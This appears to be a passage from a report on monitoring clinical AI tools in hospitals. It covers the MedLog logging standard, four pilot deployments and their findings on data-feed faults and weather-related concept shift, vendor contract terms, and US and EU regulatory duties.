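Hospitals need someone with the authority to act when something changes unexpectedly. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, who urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding one result, suspending the tool across a unit and putting it back into use. After a feed fault, the decision to restart the tool is easy to get wrong because the model itself has not changed. Staff could first compare the model's inputs for a few patients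 with those patients' records.

Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes a brief in which the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and health-care organisations. Doctors are badly placed to notice a data-feed fault when imputation has hidden it.

### The MedLog protocol

To explain a wrong score, an investigator needs to know what input the model received at the time. Noori and colleagues first posted MedLog, a standard for recording this, in October 2025. It specifies a nine-field record for each model run.

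| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | An event number and the times when the model ran and retrieved its inputs |
| Model | The model and its version |
| User | The program or person that called the model |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output |
| Inputs | The features or prompt, or a pointer to them |
| Artifacts | Optional internal details, such as uncertainty estimates or documents the model retrieved |
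| Outputs | The score, text or recommendation meant for people |
| Outcomes | Later actions and events, where someone can link them |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

For a risk score, the investigator can use the target and header to find the right record, then run the same model version on the same inputs. For a language model that looks up documents, the investigator also needs the artifacts, because those documents affect the model's answer.

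The inputs field may not show why an input had a particular value. A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, for example, could be the patient's result or the median that preprocessing inserted after rejecting 88.4. None of the nine fields is specifically for the original result or the version of the mapping table, so a hospital should also record both.

The software sends the first part of each record when the model starts and adds the output, outcome and feedback later, so a run that fails partway leaves a partial record. If the scheduled job never starts, there is no record, and to detect this the hospital has to compare the number of records with the number it expected.

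### Limiting what the log stores

Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital would log gigabytes to terabytes a day. BEACON runs every five minutes, and its runs on 212 patients produced 223,840 records. Its two models together use about 900 features, so storing every feature for each record would have meant roughly 200 million values.

The Bern team stored pointers to the database instead. This saves space, but the team can reconstruct the inputs only if the database keeps old values. If staff overwrite an entry, the pointer could lead to a value that the model never received.

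Hospitals can also log everything during a pilot or after an update, then keep full details for only a sample of runs and delete those details sooner than the summaries. A lost diagnosis code lowers scores, so a hospital that keeps details only for patients scored as high-risk would discard the records it needs to investigate the loss. If a model gives 10,000 scores a day and a fault affects 200 of them, a random 1% sample would include about two affected scores a day, enough to investigate the fault within a week or so but too few to detect it quickly.

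Noori and colleagues acknowledge that selective logging can bias the records. They also warn that an organisation could appear to reduce errors by logging fewer kinds of event.

### The four pilots

| Place | Use | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warnings of organ failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warnings of severe tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
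| New York | Predictions of missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern log showed that old lactate results affected BEACON's scores. In Ho Chi Minh City, the log showed that alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering. A likely reason is that most of the training patients came from studies that stopped recording around the fifth day, before recovery. However, the system created a record only when the predicted probability exceeded 50%, so the log could not show which deteriorating patients the model had missed.

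The San Diego pilot logged the answers of a language model that reads notes to answer questions for a national quality measure. The model answered each question several times, and on average 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed. Agreement was lower for questions that required interpretation. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of the patients evaluated. High agreement doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because a model that reads an out-of-date note can give the same wrong answer every time.

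The New York pilot followed an Epic model that estimates whether a patient will miss an appointment. Its developers used more than 7 million appointments from 2014 to 2017. Staff at Mount Sinai Health System may use its scores to decide whom to call or when to double-book. Noori and colleagues matched the model's predictions from May to December 2025 with the National Weather Service's archive of severe weather.

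On ordinary days, patients missed 18.8% of appointments and the model's AUROC was 0.646, which is weak. During heat waves, severe thunderstorms, flash floods and winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points. The largest fall in AUROC for any of the four kinds of weather was 0.084, to about 0.56, so the typical fall was smaller.

This looks mainly like concept shift. The model's 22 inputs describe the appointment and the patient's history, and a patient with the same inputs is more likely to stay home in a storm. Monitoring the inputs would probably not have revealed the problem. Recalibration for stormy days could correct the average prediction but not the ranking, which got worse because the weather affected some patients more than others.

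The log also showed that the model underestimated the risk of missed evening appointments. The average predicted risk was 31.7%, but patients missed 58.5% of these appointments. They made up only 0.07% of the records, so they hardly affected the overall figures. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments, compared with 5.9% of those at other times, which suggests that the model had learned mainly from a different kind of visit.

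### What hospitals ask of vendors

The American Hospital Association argues in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell. It wants standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users how well a tool is performing. Its main reason is that hospitals often cannot see inside a model to find its flaws.

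That is a good reason to hold vendors responsible for changes to the model. It is a weaker reason to hold them responsible for a broken feed, because the hospital can inspect its own inputs and the vendor often can't. A contract should therefore require the vendor to announce new model versions and changes to the required inputs, and the hospital to tell the vendor about new codes, units and test methods. These notices are most useful if they give the date of the change and the affected identifiers, so that staff can test the mapping beforehand.

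Access to performance data should include the logged inputs and scores as well as the vendor's summary, since an average over many customers can hide a fault at one hospital. Vendors have a legitimate reason to resist sharing the logs, because someone with enough inputs and outputs could copy a proprietary model. Noori and colleagues note this risk and recommend technical safeguards and agreements against reverse engineering.

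The hospital also needs the right to switch the model off immediately, without the vendor's consent or a financial penalty. If other software depends on the score, the contract should specify how that software will work without it. If the software replaced missing scores with zero, every patient would appear safe to staff.

### US rules on model changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its marketing submission for a device. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

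Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that a telehealth trade group wants the FDA to use such plans for generative AI too, and wants manufacturers to be held accountable.

These plans cover changes to the device but not to the hospital's data, so they do not apply when a laboratory changes its creatinine unit. Retraining under such a plan could even build the unit mismatch into the new version.

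A model that a hospital builds for its own patients and never submits to the FDA has no such plan. US law also excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if clinicians can independently review its recommendations. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards won't apply to decision-support or administrative tools. It argues that hospitals often build decision-support tools for short-term needs, lasting perhaps six months, and that extra requirements would delay them. But a laboratory can change a test in that time, and hospital-built tools are particularly likely to depend on local codes. The New York model would count as administrative, although its errors can affect who gets an appointment.

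### US transparency rules for record software

A US health department rule known as HTI-1 covers some tools that the FDA does not. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. The information includes how the developer monitors a tool's validity over time, how well the tool works on local data, if measured, and when updates are due.

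The rule requires disclosures, which can show a hospital that nobody has checked a model locally. It doesn't require anyone to do that check or to give warning when a laboratory changes a test. For a model that the hospital built, the software must provide a place to record the same information, but the software's developer doesn't have to supply it.

The department's later HTI-5 proposal would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support, according to ECRI's summary of its February 2026 response. The news site HIT Consultant reports that ECRI argues decision support lacks enforceable transparency requirements. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring the same disclosures in their contracts.

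### The FDA's project with ECRI

The FDA has also hired ECRI to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a group of participating hospitals, 12 months of data from devices in use, and public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027.

Because the project measures performance, it could detect the effects of a changed data feed as well as a changed model. Finding the cause would still require information from the hospital. The project covers AI-enabled devices, so it appears to exclude decision support that isn't legally a device, including many hospital-built models.

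ECRI's separate, broader reporting network accepts reports about any AI tool that may have contributed to an error in care. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them. Nearly a third of the 124 quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders ECRI surveyed had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey covers only errors that someone noticed, so it probably leaves out most alerts that failed to appear.

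### European monitoring duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. This duty covers a loss of accuracy from any cause, including a change in the data feed, but the manufacturer may need the hospital's help to identify the cause.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. Providers must monitor their systems after sale. They can describe planned changes in advance, much as they can in the United States. Hospitals must monitor a system's operation, inform the provider of risks and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

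Hospitals must also make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Of these rules, this one comes closest to covering a change in the data source. A hospital that maintains its own mapping table would have to keep it suitable for the model, but an outside laboratory's choice of test kit may be beyond the hospital's control.

The Act's duties do not yet apply to these medical devices. The 2024 text set a starting date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

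The Medical Device Regulation exempts tools that a hospital makes and uses itself from most requirements if no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs and several other conditions hold. The hospital must still review its experience with the tool and correct problems. The AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices usually do not apply to such a tool either, because no outside body has to assess it.

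### Central or local monitoring

When outcomes are rare, central monitoring can measure accuracy more precisely by pooling cases across hospitals. Michigan's infection model had 188 cases in a year. Ten similar hospitals would have about 1,880, which would cut the margin of error in AUROC to about a third. A central body could also notice that accuracy fell at every hospital that installed the same software release. It wouldn't have to rely on vendors to publish bad results.

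It would also help hospitals that cannot do the work themselves. The American Hospital Association points out that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for continuing measurement. The problem extends beyond small hospitals. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a report in which 93% of health systems were deploying AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

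Most feed faults are local, which favors local monitoring. If one of 20 equally large hospitals loses its diagnosis codes and its model's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the average across the hospitals falls only to 0.785. Someone at the hospital could find the empty column the next morning and would know whom to call. A central project that gathers a year of data and publishes dashboards is too slow for this. Sending full logs to a central body would also expose patients' data.

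Daily input checks should therefore stay local to each hospital, even if a small hospital needs a vendor or a larger neighbour to run them. Pooling results across hospitals is better suited to tracking accuracy. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep their full logs and share only aggregated or de-identified results, in return for comparisons with other sites. Hospitals could also share the dates when their laboratories and vendors made changes. An analyst could then check, for example, whether accuracy fell only at the hospitals that had switched to a new test kit.
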